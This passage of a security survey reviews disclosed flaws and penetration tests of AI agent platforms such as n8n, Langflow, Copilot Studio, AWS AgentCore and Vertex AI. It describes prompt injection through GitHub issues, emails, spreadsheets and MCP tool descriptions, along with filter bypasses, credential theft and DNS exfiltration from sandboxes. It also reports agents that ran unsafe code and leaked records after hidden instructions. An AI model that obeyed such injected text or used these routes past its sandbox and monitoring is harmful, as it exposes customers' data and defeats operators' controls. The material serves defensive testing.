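Two more advisories show the same difficulty of enforcing a rule everywhere. n8n lets an owner restrict which web domains a credential may be sent to. *CVE-2026-65596* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reports that the ordinary web-request node enforced this restriction but the node for GraphQL, another style of API, did not. Someone who could edit workflows could therefore send the credential to their own server. NixOS's *n8n before 1.123.73 Credential Exposure via Error Logging* describes three nodes that wrote plain-text credentials into stored error details, where users could read them,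 although n8n's credentials API hides the same values.

n8n has hundreds of nodes, and these flaws arose where one node or endpoint lacked a check that others had. A tester who finds that the web-request node handles the payment key correctly still has to try the other nodes that can use it.

### The encryption key and the database

n8n encrypts credentials before it saves them to its database. According to n8n's *Set a custom encryption key*, it creates a random key for this on its first launch. n8n's *Specify user folder path* shows that the key and the default database file sit in the same folder. Anyone who copies that folder, perhaps from a badly protected backup, has both the encrypted payment key and the means to decrypt it.

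A flaw that lets an attacker read files can have the same result. In January 2026, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (2026) warned of one that outsiders could exploit without logging in, with the maximum severity score of 10. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in automation tool* reports that the attacker needed a web form built with n8n and reachable from the internet, and that experts disagreed about how serious the flaw was. A shop that took complaints through such a form would have been exposed, but one that used n8n only for internal jobs might not have had one.

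Leaked access tokens provide another route. GitGuardian, which searches for exposed secrets, found n8n API tokens that often seemed to belong to owners or administrators. It warns that this access could be a first step towards obtaining the encryption key on servers without the fix for a flaw in n8n's Git node.

Replacing n8n's encryption key is a lot of work. After two critical flaws in February 2026, Pillar Security advised operators to upgrade, change the encryption key and replace stored credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Critical Flaws in n8n AI Workflow Automation Platform Allow Complete Takeover*. But n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* says there is no command for changing the master key on an existing database, so the operator has to set up a new server and database, export the credentials in plain text, import them, and recreate the users and projects.

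n8n does offer routine rotation of a second key, which encrypts the credentials and is itself encrypted with the master key. However, n8n re-encrypts each credential only when someone next updates it, so a payment key that nobody edits stays under the old data key. Neither kind of replacement helps against a thief who already has the old master key and a copy of the old database, so the shop would have to replace the payment key as well.

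### Where custom code runs

Self-hosted platforms let makers add their own code, and some run code that a model writes. The documentation and advisories for three of them show very different degrees of isolation:

| Software and setting | Where the code runs | What hostile code could reach |
|---|---|---|
| n8n 1.x with task runners off | Inside n8n's main process | Everything n8n can reach |
| n8n in internal mode | A separate process under the same user account | Everything n8n can reach, if the code escapes its sandbox |
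| n8n in external mode | A separate container | Other tasks on the same runner, if the code escapes |
| Langflow's public flows before version 1.9.0 | On the server, with no sandbox | Whatever Langflow can reach |
| Flowise's CSV Agent before version 3.1.3 | A Python environment without a proper sandbox | Whatever Flowise's service account can reach |

In n8n, task runners execute custom code. n8n's *Set up task runners* calls internal mode "insecure by design" and recommends external mode for production. Internal mode is deprecated but is still the default in n8n's list of settings.

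GitLab's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) describes a flaw whose impact depends on this setting. Someone with permission to edit workflows could run code outside the JavaScript sandbox. In internal mode, this could give them control of the whole n8n host, including the payment key. In external mode, it might expose only other tasks on the runner. Internal mode would probably fall under "process separation", the largest isolation category in Hu Wei's study.

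Flowise, another visual builder, has a CSV Agent that answers questions about spreadsheet files by having a model write Python and then running it. According to BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026), Flowise checked this code against a list of forbidden content and then ran it in Pyodide without a proper sandbox. An outsider who could get text into an exposed flow could, without logging in, make the model write code that passed the check and took over the Flowise service account. Version 3.1.3 fixes this.

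A sandbox can limit the damage from harmful programs that a list of forbidden content fails to anticipate. Pyodide is a version of Python built on WebAssembly, the technology in the study's strictest isolation category, so a survey that recorded only the technology could easily have rated this design too highly.

### Langflow and features that need no login

Langflow's flaws mostly concern who can run code at all. In 2025, anyone who could reach the server could make a function that checked custom code execute that code. Langflow fixed this in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login.

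Langflow lets makers share a flow, its name for a workflow, so that anyone with the link can run it. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) explains that this feature also accepted a replacement definition of the flow from the visitor, including new Python code, and ran it with no sandbox. Requiring a login couldn't fix this, because the feature has to work without one. It should have run only the version that the maker had saved. Langflow released a fix in version 1.9.0, but *CVE-2026-48519* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source flaws, then reported that visitors could supply their own code in versions before 1.9.2, which suggests that the first fix was incomplete.

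In a product whose flows contain Python, anyone who can change a flow can run code on the server. A tester should therefore treat every function that accepts a flow, even a preview or validation step, as a possible way to run code.

Some installations may not ask for a password. Langflow has an automatic login feature, and Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) describes a chain of flaws that leads from this feature to control of the server. Attackers were already using the chain in August. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists an authentication bypass in versions up to 1.10.3, as well as a flaw that let someone get around a "localhost-only" restriction and create MCP server configurations. At the shop, a stranger might be able to use the second flaw to add tools to the agent without a maker or reviewer being involved. In November, The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow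 Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reported two more critical flaws that outsiders could exploit, both fixed in version 1.13.0.

### What the operator has to do

An agent framework leaves many decisions about identity and isolation to the organization that deploys it. That organization decides who can reach the server, how staff sign in, which system account the software uses, where the encryption key is kept, and whether custom code gets its own container. n8n recommends external mode, which runs custom code in a second container, but the organization has to set up and pay for that container. n8n considers it reasonable to skip this to save money only if the server is isolated and holds nothing but trusted or mock data.

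The operator also has to install every fix. When Microsoft fixed the problem of missing audit records in Purview, its customers didn't have to install anything. An operator on n8n's 1.x line needed at least five updates, from version 1.123.10 to 1.123.73, to get each fix promptly for the credential and file-reading flaws in this section alone.

Many operators evidently don't install fixes promptly, since attackers keep trying old flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) shows that the US government added this Langflow flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. The same page includes a social media post from November 2026, about a year and a half after the fix, about an attacker trying the flaw on a decoy server, apparently in search of keys for AI services.

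In *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)*, AhnLab listed no patch as of 27 July for a flaw that allowed remote code execution, and told operators to keep Langflow off external networks. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported on 1 September that attackers were using another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which also needed no login. An organization that had already restricted Langflow to its internal network would have been much harder to attack through either flaw.

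Upgrades need testing too, because they can change permissions. n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes* describes a release, still in early access in November 2026, that tightens several defaults. For example, v3.0 stops loading unverified community nodes, which earlier versions allowed by default. But it also removes an Enterprise setting for external secrets, and unless the operator creates custom roles first, every project editor and administrator gains access to those secrets. After the upgrade, older versions can't read newly saved credentials, so rolling back requires a database backup.

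### Reading and changing the code

Self-hosting lets the shop do things that a closed cloud service doesn't. It can check claims against the code, which is sometimes more restrictive than the description. Hu Wei found several projects that seemed to let agents create more agents without limit, but their code set a maximum depth or blocked the repetition. The shop can also keep customer records and the payment key on its own network, and choose stricter isolation than the default.

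Published code also makes detailed advisories possible. The n8n advisory identified the kinds of credential at risk, so an operator could work out which keys to replace. Because their code is public, n8n and Langflow have longer public lists of flaws, while the vendor of a closed product can repair flaws without announcing them. But attackers can read the same code and fixes, so updating slowly is more dangerous.

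If no patch exists, a company with capable programmers can have them remove the vulnerable function. The company then has to reapply and retest that change whenever it installs a new version. For a small company, blocking outside access to the server is usually more realistic.

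## Penetration tests and laboratory experiments

Source code can show that a security check exists, but testing whether it works requires attacking the running system. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues attacked two unnamed commercial agent products to find out whether companies with strict coding standards and formal security reviews avoid the flaws common in open-source agents. Both products had the same kinds of flaws.

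### A coding assistant

The first product helps developers fix bugs on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report problems as "issues". When a developer tags an issue, the assistant reads it, copies the project's files and finds the faulty lines. It then proposes a fix, which a person accepts or rejects.

The IBM team had the source code, a diagram of the infrastructure and an isolated copy of the product. They say the code saved time but wasn't essential. The weaker of their two attackers could only read the project, open issues and comment, and had to wait for an owner to tag the issue.

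This was enough to tamper with the proposed fix. When an issue contradicted the code, the assistant often followed the issue, so a made-up error report could lead it to recommend a harmful change. The owner might not notice, because GitHub's normal view can hide text that the assistant still reads. The assistant also posted detailed comments after failed attacks, so an attacker could practise on her own project first.

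The same attacker could run code on the assistant's server. The developers had limited the assistant to a list of permitted commands, but some of these had little-known features that start other programs. The filter did not block them because it matched text patterns without working out what a command would do. From the server, the team connected to an outside machine and reached storage that held copies of other projects.

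The developers thought the product was safe for three reasons. They treated the tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent", but an owner can't consent to text she can't see. They also trusted the command filter and the existing cloud infrastructure, which hosted ordinary applications and had monitoring for unusual activity. The monitoring raised no alarm because the harmful actions came from a trusted internal service.

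A supervisor who approves the shop's refunds could be misled in the same way as the GitHub owner. The approval screen should show the order number and amount that the tool will use, not just the agent's summary of the complaint.

### An agent-building platform

The second product resembles the platforms that companies use to build their own agents. An AI service provider had extended its chat playground so that users could pick ready-made tools, write new ones and publish an agent at a public web address. The researchers assumed that the attacker was an ordinary user targeting the provider's servers. They mention no special access in this test.

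Two of the tools ran code on those servers. One was a Python interpreter, which ran code the model wrote. When the team asked for code that would connect the server to an outside machine, the model noted that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. The other was a builder for custom tools, which ran code that users supplied. Its debugging page ran a tool with any inputs the user typed, without involving the model, so the model could not block harmful requests there.

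Running customers' code is part of what such a platform is for, so the provider has to contain it. Here the code ran in a container with several weaknesses:

- The container allowed outbound connections to any address, so code could send data anywhere.
- It did little to filter the requests that programs make to the operating system, and left sensitive resources of the host machine within reach.
- It held certificates, the addresses of internal services and other details that could help an intruder go further.
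- Its storage outlived the session, so files from one run were still there in later containers.

Leftover files are a particular worry for a company that shares a platform with strangers. If the shop's agent saved a customer's order history in a temporary file, another user of the platform might find it. The researchers describe this as a risk, but they don't report reading another user's data or getting from the container into the provider's other systems.

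The developers had kept restrictions light because they saw the product as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before putting agents into production. But users couldn't fix the provider's network or containers, and they could publish an agent straight from the playground. A tester can check for leftover files by saving a harmless marker file, then looking for it in a later session and from a second account.

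The team reported its findings to the people responsible for the products, but the paper doesn't describe any repairs.

### Whether matters have improved

Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code in February 2026 to judge progress since 2025. They chose it because companies often base their own agents on influential open-source projects.

OpenClaw had many defences, including lists where users could set who may message the agent and which tools it may use, and the option to run tools in containers. However, the main session ran outside a container by default. The lists also applied at several levels, with complicated rules about which one took priority, so a user could weaken the protection by mistake.

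The researchers also warn that a hidden instruction could, in theory, make OpenClaw change its own settings or code and turn off its defences. They attribute this risk to letting an agent act with all of its user's power, and say no single patch can remove it. In their view, agents' attack surfaces have grown beyond what typical developers understand, and researchers should supply sandboxes that developers can plug in.

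This is a reasonable reading of OpenClaw, but only retesting the two products from 2025 would show whether they have improved.

### Test agents in Copilot Studio

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an experiment with an agent much like the shop's. Tenable, which sells a product for securing AI systems, built a travel-booking agent that could create, look up and change reservations in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files and lists. The customers and their card numbers were fake. Tenable gave the agent written instructions on what it must not do.

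Tenable gave the agent a tool that fetches one record at a time, expecting this to limit each customer to a single reservation. When the testers asked for three reservations by number, the agent called the tool three times and returned the card details from all of them. They also got it to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, because the tool that let customers change their travel dates could change every other field too.

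The tools didn't check whether a reservation belonged to the user or which fields the user could edit, so an attacker only needed to chat with the agent. A travel agency's customers wouldn't normally have SharePoint accounts, so the tools presumably ran on the maker's credentials. The fix was also up to the maker, and Tenable recommends storing sensitive data separately and letting customers change only the fields they need to.

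Tenable's experiment proves that a Copilot Studio agent can fail this way. Because Tenable chose the tools, records and instructions, the experiment doesn't show how many real agents have the same configuration.

*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on a simplified replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built and Microsoft had used to promote Copilot Studio. The replica acted on any email that reached its inbox and could send replies to any address. A single email from an outsider made it send out a file of customer accounts, and another made it send dozens of Salesforce records, without any employee clicking anything. Sharbat works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

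Microsoft rated the problem critical and fixed it about two months after Zenity's report in February 2025. Sharbat's later tests suggested that the fix works mainly by recognising injected text, and he expects differently worded injections to get through. A company can also reduce the risk by restricting who can trigger the agent and where it can send email.

### Defences that held in Copilot Studio

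Pluto Security, another security company, published a broader examination of Copilot Studio in May 2026. It built agents in a research account, attacked them in many ways, and reported both the failed and the successful attacks.

Several of Copilot Studio's defences worked. Pluto tried more than 20 ways of disguising an internal address so that an agent's web request would reach a system closed to outsiders. Copilot Studio blocked them all because it looks up the actual address behind a name before connecting. Text from one anonymous conversation didn't appear in another. Agents that need no login couldn't use Computer Use, the tool that operates a web browser. The agent didn't use a document from a private SharePoint site in its answers until Pluto made the site public.

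These results are reassuring, but they cover only what Pluto tried. They concern web requests and conversations, so they don't show whether Copilot Studio isolates running code better than the agent-building platform the IBM team tested.

Pluto also found that Copilot Studio caught hidden instructions worded as commands but missed ones with the same intent worded as ordinary product information. In those cases, the agent passed on the attacker's web address as a clickable link without showing its source. If the courier's tracking tool included such a link in its description, the shop's customers would see it as the shop's own advice.

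The agent fetched tool descriptions again at the start of every chat session. If a supplier changed a description after the maker had approved it, the new text would take effect in the next session without notice to the maker.

Anyone with the System Customizer role, which companies often give to developers, could also read screenshots from other people's Computer Use sessions. Pluto confirmed this with an account that had only that role. In one test, the browser hid a password in the screenshot, but the conversation transcript contained it in plain text.

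Investigators can also use the transcripts to see the model's stated reasons for choosing each tool, which could help explain why the shop's agent paid $480. In Pluto's tests, the transcripts became available about 30 minutes after a session ended.

Pluto sent three findings to Microsoft and withheld the wording that got past the filter while the two companies discussed them.

### The same attacks on different frameworks

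An attack on one agent can't show whether the model or the platform was at fault. To find out, testers must run the same attacks on the same models through different agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools).

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) report the largest such comparison covered here. Both work at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring and security software. They ran 45 attacks on 18 models through 11 frameworks and a baseline with no framework, 9,720 trials in total. Each agent had an ordinary task, a set of genuine tools and a malicious MCP server, which usually hid its instructions in a tool description. The researchers also planted a secret in a file and set up a server to record anything the agent sent out.

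Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. The choice of model made a huge difference, with rates from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Most frameworks differed very little:

| Framework | Attacks that succeeded | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | It rarely completes the outgoing call that the attack needs |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | It refuses to load two tools with the same name |
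| Eight other frameworks and the baseline | 23.4% to 26.1% | None of them checks tool descriptions |
| smolagents | 34.4% | It presents tools to the model as program code |

A trial usually counted as a "success" if the agent made the call the attacker wanted. The secret verifiably reached the researchers' server in 255 trials, about 3% of those scored. That figure understates the danger, because many of the attacker's tools were dummies that recorded a call without sending anything.

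Pydantic AI's lower rate comes almost entirely from its rule about tool names. The rule stopped 250 trials before the model saw anything, and 25% of the attacks in the remaining trials succeeded, about the same as in the other frameworks. Four of those frameworks, including LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit, would have failed or dropped a tool when two names clashed. The researchers avoided this by merging the tool lists and keeping the malicious version. This may have removed a real difference between the frameworks, so the close agreement in their results is open to doubt.

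Individual models' success rates also varied more between set-ups than the averages did. Across the nine set-ups with similar overall rates, a typical model's rate varied by about 10 percentage points, and Llama 4 Maverick's by 36.5. The shop therefore can't assume that a model's result in one framework will hold in another.

The researchers reported the unchecked descriptions to four organisations, all of which declined to treat them as a flaw. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control an MCP server, and that its documentation describes those servers as trusted. The researchers also tried a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions, which caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

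*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with eight models on three open-source frameworks. The average scores, out of 100, were 51.8 on OpenClaw, 50.4 on Hermes and 52.3 on NanoClaw. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 15.2 points lower on Hermes than on OpenClaw, while GLM-5 scored 9.4 points higher. The scores combine safety with whether the agent noticed the attack and finished its task, so a lower score doesn't always mean more harm. Hermes's stricter tool permissions caused some of DeepSeek's calls to fail, which accounts for part of its lower score.

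In a smaller experiment, by contrast, resistance to attack varied more between frameworks than between models. Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, tried 13 attacks on five models, once each in AutoGen and CrewAI. Agents resisted 52.3% of the attacks in AutoGen and 30.8% in CrewAI. The models' rates ranged only from 38.5% to 46.2%, a difference of two attacks out of 26.

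Only 130 tests were run, which is weak evidence about the models, and one of the 13 "attacks" was a request for legitimate student data, meant as a baseline. The framework result deserves more attention because AG2, the most resistant framework in the Dynatrace study, is an offshoot of AutoGen. Nguyen and Husain attribute the resistance to how AutoGen's agents hand work to one another, while Shaikh and Montaruli attribute it to how AG2 carries out tool calls. Neither team tested its explanation by changing only that feature.

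*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,876 attack tasks. It reports that 55.7% of attacks on Google's Agent Development Kit succeeded when a third party hid the instructions. Attacks on Claude Code, the most robust agent tested, succeeded more than 25% of the time. The agents used different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the framework alone.

An agent's design can also affect how often attacks succeed, even when the model stays the same. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) compares two designs using four models, with 500 attacks on each model in each design. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded against agents that decided one step at a time, and 79.05% against agents that wrote a plan first. Planning lowered the success rate for three of the four models.

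### The same attacks under different permissions

Changing what an agent is allowed to do can have a larger effect. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, compares several sets of controls using 313 test cases. Each case starts after an agent has proposed an action, so the results measure the controls, not the model's resistance to manipulation.

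With no controls, 98.3% of attacks succeeded. When ordinary code checked each action against a set of rules, the success rate fell to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox enforced by the operating system reduced it to 7.7%. The full set of controls wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

Written instructions were far less effective. Jing told three models to require approval before any dangerous operation, but they still allowed 78.1% of those operations. Tenable's travel agent also had restrictive instructions.

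Jing designed both the controls and the attacks, so other attackers might succeed more often. Most of the sandbox results also come from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real one, the overall success rate was almost the same, at 7.6%, but the results for individual attacks often differed.

Add-on software that looks for suspicious behaviour brought smaller gains in tests by Li and colleagues, who added three such products to OpenClaw and tried them with five models. Two of the products usually raised the overall score by two to eight points, and the third made little difference on average. In tests of GLM-5 with instructions hidden in outside content, one product reduced harmful outcomes from 9.4% to 5.0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 96.1% to 85.1%.

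## Disclosed flaws in default roles and the credentials that code can reach

Suppose a developer at the shop deploys the order-lookup agent. The cloud platform needs an account to run the agent's code under, so she lets the deployment tool create one. The agent works, and nobody looks at the account again. If an attacker later gets the agent to run his code, the damage he can do depends on the account's permissions, which no one at the shop chose.

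### How code gets its credentials

An agent's code needs credentials to read a database or save a file. A permanent key stored beside the code could easily be stolen, so cloud platforms use a metadata service. This web service supplies temporary credentials for the virtual machine's role and is reachable only from inside that machine.

Any program on the machine can use the service, including a downloaded library, a command written by the model or an intruder's script. According to AWS, AgentCore supplies credentials whichever network mode the customer chooses.

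In tests by Sonrai Security, an isolated code interpreter could reach S3, AWS's storage service, but not most other AWS services. Credentials copied out of the interpreter worked on those other services too. An AWS filter refused code containing the metadata service's address, but Sonrai got past it by writing the same request differently.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to run code. If an agent has a tool that fetches web pages, the attacker may be able to make it fetch the metadata service's address and repeat the response. Pluto Security tested Copilot Studio for a similar weakness but failed to reach internal addresses through it. A stricter version of the metadata service requires a two-step exchange that a simple page fetch can't normally complete.

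In November 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that AgentCore still accepted the older one-step request. Since 14 February 2026, AWS has launched all new agents with only the stricter two-step version, and customers can turn off the older one on existing agents. The two-step version blocks simple page fetches, but code running on the machine can still complete both steps.

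### The AgentCore starter-toolkit role

AWS's starter toolkit is a command-line program that deploys an agent to AgentCore in a few steps. If the developer doesn't specify a role, the toolkit creates one. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock*, published in April 2026, reports that this role could access far more than the agent's own resources because its permissions used wildcards, which stand for every resource of a given type in the AWS account.

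| What the role could do | What this gives alone | What the other permissions add |
|---|---|---|
| Download any container image, the packaged software of an agent or other program | Source code and settings files | A way to use what the files reveal, such as memory IDs |
| Read and change any agent's memory | Little, without the memory's hard-to-guess ID | The ID, from the agent's image |
| Run code in any code interpreter | The permissions of that interpreter's own role | Clues in the images about what to look for |
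| Call any other agent | Whatever that agent agrees to do | The chance to alter its memory first |

An attacker can combine the wildcards in the first two rows. Reading a memory requires its ID, which contains random characters, so the memory permission alone isn't much use. But Unit 42 downloaded an agent's image and found the memory ID in a settings file.

The interpreters extend the reach again because each can have its own role:

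reach of a compromised agent = its own role + the roles of all code interpreters + whatever other agents will do for it

An attacker who controlled the shop's order-lookup agent might read customers' conversations with the refund agent. The attacker might also add a false memory that someone had approved a $480 refund, then call the refund agent and ask for the refund.

Unit 42 used its own test agents to document the image download and the recovered ID. It relied on the text of the role's policy for its claims about the interpreters and calls to other agents. The policy text is good evidence of what AWS would allow, though an attacker would have to compromise one agent first.

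Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025, and AWS clarified its position on 28 January 2026. AWS acknowledged that the generated roles didn't follow least privilege, said they "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation. Unit 42 doesn't mention any change to the role itself.

Published descriptions of the role differ. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes a default role that could also read all of the account's S3 storage and had full access to its DynamoDB databases and stored secrets. The toolkit's guide, AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, lists a narrower role that has no access to memories or interpreters but can still download every image. These may be different versions of the role. A tester has to read the policy in the customer's account, because existing roles don't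 change when AWS updates its documentation.

Companies that write their own roles can inherit some of the same problems. The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* also allows the agent to download every image. It lets the agent supply an unverified user ID too, although on the same page AWS tells production customers with signed user tokens to deny that permission.

### When permission to run code amounts to holding a role

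A person can also obtain an agent's credentials without attacking the agent. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* pointed out that anyone allowed to use a code interpreter can have it run code under the interpreter's role, and so can use that role's permissions.

BeyondTrust found the same problem in all four types of AgentCore environment it examined: hosted agents, a managed version called Harness, code interpreters and custom browsers. For hosted agents and Harness, a single permission lets someone run commands on the agent's machine with full administrator rights. The commands bypass the agent, so they never reach the model and its guardrails don't apply.

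The attacker also needs the agent's identifier, and the agent must accept AWS's signed requests, which is the default. Agents that accept only signed user tokens reject these commands.

AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes the permission. The shop might give that policy to a contractor who maintains its agents but has no access to the customer database. If the refund agent's role gives access to the database, the contractor can obtain the role's credentials and open the database too. Someone who can also create environments and assign roles to them can pick a more powerful role than any existing agent uses.

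Running commands is an intended feature, so the fix is to restrict who can use it. AWS recommends giving the permission only to people who need it, and BeyondTrust suggests blocking it across the organisation except for a short list of accounts. Code interpreters and custom browsers can also run without a role, which leaves no credentials to steal, but hosted agents always need a role.

When Sonrai wrote its article, customers couldn't attach access rules to an individual AgentCore resource. AWS now supports such rules for hosted agents, so the shop can list in one place who may use the refund agent.

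### The isolated mode that still allowed DNS lookups

AWS originally described the code interpreter's sandbox mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust and Unit 42 each found that code in this mode could still use DNS, the system that translates internet names into numeric addresses.

An attacker could use DNS lookups to communicate with code in the sandbox without opening an ordinary connection. A lookup normally reaches a server controlled by the domain's owner, so code can put stolen information in the name it looks up, and the owner can read it there. The server's reply can carry instructions back to the code.

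The attacker first had to get his own code into the interpreter. BeyondTrust demonstrated this with hidden instructions in a spreadsheet of the kind a customer might upload for analysis. The interpreter then sent out test files containing invented customer records and payment keys, which it could read only because its role had permission to do so.

BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025. AWS released a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it, and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that sandbox mode needed DNS to reach S3. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. AWS blocked the channel on 15 April.

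Meanwhile, AWS had recommended VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to the customer's own private network, to anyone who needed complete isolation. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested the available modes on 26 April:

| Mode | Could it look up outside names? | What else could it connect to? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | The whole internet |
| Sandbox | No | S3 |
| VPC without a DNS filter | Yes | AWS services that the customer had connected |
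| VPC with a DNS filter | No | AWS services that the customer had connected |

A company that switched to VPC mode without setting up the filter could therefore have a gap that sandbox mode no longer has. AWS's advice mentioned DNS controls, but customers have to configure them as a separate service.

Gebala only looked up ordinary names and didn't try to send data out. He also warns that an attacker might be able to use sandbox mode's access to S3 to copy files to their own storage if the interpreter's role allowed it, though he didn't test this. The shop should therefore restrict which storage the role can write to, even in sandbox mode.

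### Two fixes for one package-name check

Agents sometimes need extra software packages to analyse a file. AWS's development kit for Python has a function that adds a package's name to an installation command and runs the command in the code interpreter. The function has to check the name first, because extra text in the name could run as a separate command.

The first check rejected five special characters but missed another way to start a new command, according to *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026). AWS fixed this in version 1.6.1, released in April 2026, and disclosed the flaw on 17 June in *CVE-2026-12530* (2026). The new check required package names to match a pattern, but the pattern accepted almost anything in the part for optional extras. Sergio Garcia, the BeyondTrust researcher who had found the first flaw, bypassed this check too.

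AWS released the second fix, version 1.18.1, in July and disclosed the flaw in *CVE-2026-16796* (2026). The update tightened the pattern and made the interpreter treat the whole name as text. Treating the name as text is more dependable because AWS doesn't have to predict every harmful name. Databases can prevent SQL injection in much the same way.

To use either flaw, an attacker had to influence a package name that the application passed to the function. The attacker could then run commands inside the interpreter and, if the interpreter had a role, obtain that role's credentials. The flaws matter more in applications that let users choose packages but not write code, since users who can already get the agent to run any code gain little from them.

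The development kit is part of the customer's application, so each customer has to install the update. A company that installed only version 1.6.1 after the June bulletin was still exposed to the second flaw. In June, AWS warned customers who couldn't upgrade not to pass function names supplied or influenced by outsiders, and in July it extended the warning to names generated by the model.

### Google's default service agent

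Agent Engine is the part of Google Cloud's Vertex AI that hosts agents. By default, its agents ran under a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can work inside a customer's project (a container for cloud resources). The same account could serve all of a project's agents.

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported that code in an agent could obtain this account's credentials from the metadata service and use them to read every storage bucket in the project. If the shop kept scanned payroll records in the same project as its order-lookup agent, the agent's code could have read those too.

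The credentials also worked inside Google's own systems, where Unit 42 used them to download private images of the software that runs Agent Engine. Ordinary customer accounts couldn't open these images. Google told the researchers that separate controls prevent the service agent from changing the production images. Without those controls, one compromised agent might have endangered other customers.

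Unit 42 started by deploying its own malicious agent. A real attacker would need permission to deploy one or have to persuade a developer to install it, perhaps presented as a ready-made productivity assistant.

Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, had described a related route in *Double Agent* in January. A person with permission to update an existing agent could put new code in one of its tools, and the code would run with the service agent's permissions, which Google didn't require that person to hold. The code could read stored files and all the agents' chat sessions and memories.

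They found a second problem in Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads machine-learning work across several computers. Someone with the supposedly read-only Viewer role could open a command line with full control of the main computer and obtain credentials for reading and changing files and data in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Google said both services were "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team.

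After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers replace the service agent with their own service account. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* describes only these steps and mentions no reduction in the service agent's permissions. Google also changed how its Agent Development Kit deploys agents, so Unit 42's demonstration code may no longer work.

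With Google's newer Agent Identity, the shop can give the order-lookup and refund agents different permissions, but someone has to choose them. An older agent may still run under the service agent, so a tester should check which account each agent uses.

### Who should narrow the defaults

AWS and Google say that they document how these accounts work and that customers are responsible for limiting them. This is partly reasonable, because a deployment tool has no way to determine which customer records the shop wants its agent to read. AWS makes a similar point about the permissions needed to deploy an agent, which vary from project to project.

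The starter toolkit had just created the agent, its memory and its image repository, so it already had their names. It could have limited the role to those resources without further input from the developer. AWS's own production guidance includes a role limited to a single image repository.

The researchers argue that defaults reach production because people keep whatever works. An early AWS tutorial, *Get started with the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore starter toolkit*, makes this plausible. It told readers to accept the default values and described the default deployment method as "Suitable for production". The label referred to how the toolkit built and hosted the agent, not to the role, but a developer could easily miss the distinction. The tutorial listed the choice of a custom role under optional advanced settings.

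BeyondTrust also found the toolkit's default role in other open-source examples, and someone who copies one may never see AWS's warning. AppSec Labs, a security consultancy, criticises AWS for responding to Unit 42's findings with a documentation change.

None of these researchers counted how many production agents use the default roles. Palo Alto Networks and BeyondTrust also sell products that find or limit excessive permissions.

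Customers also can't narrow some defaults. The credentials on Agent Engine carried a fixed list of Google services they could be used for, including Gmail and Drive. The list didn't expose Gmail or Drive data, because the service agent had no permission to open it by default. Only Google could shorten the list or remove the service agent's access to Google's private images.

AWS's handling of DNS also weakens its case. It described the lookups as expected behaviour and decided not to block them, then blocked them for all customers less than four months later. AWS could have made that change earlier. A warning in the documentation was a poor substitute because it protected only the customers who read and acted on it.

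AWS now recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. In an earlier version of the documentation, AWS warned that this tool's policies were also "not suitable for production environments". Switching to the new tool doesn't remove roles that the old toolkit created.

The shop can find those roles by searching for names that begin with "AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime". In a test account, a tester can use the order-lookup agent's role to try to download the refund agent's image, read that agent's memory and run code in an interpreter that the order-lookup agent doesn't need. AWS should refuse all three requests.

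## Disclosed flaws in who may call, edit or receive data from an agent

Narrowing the refund agent's role limits what an intruder who takes over the agent can do. But the shop also relies on the platform to verify who is calling the agent, to prevent someone who can edit one agent from gaining access to others, and to stop the agent's answers from leaking customer records. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disclosed failures of all three kinds in products from ServiceNow, Google and Salesforce.

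### Calling an agent as someone else

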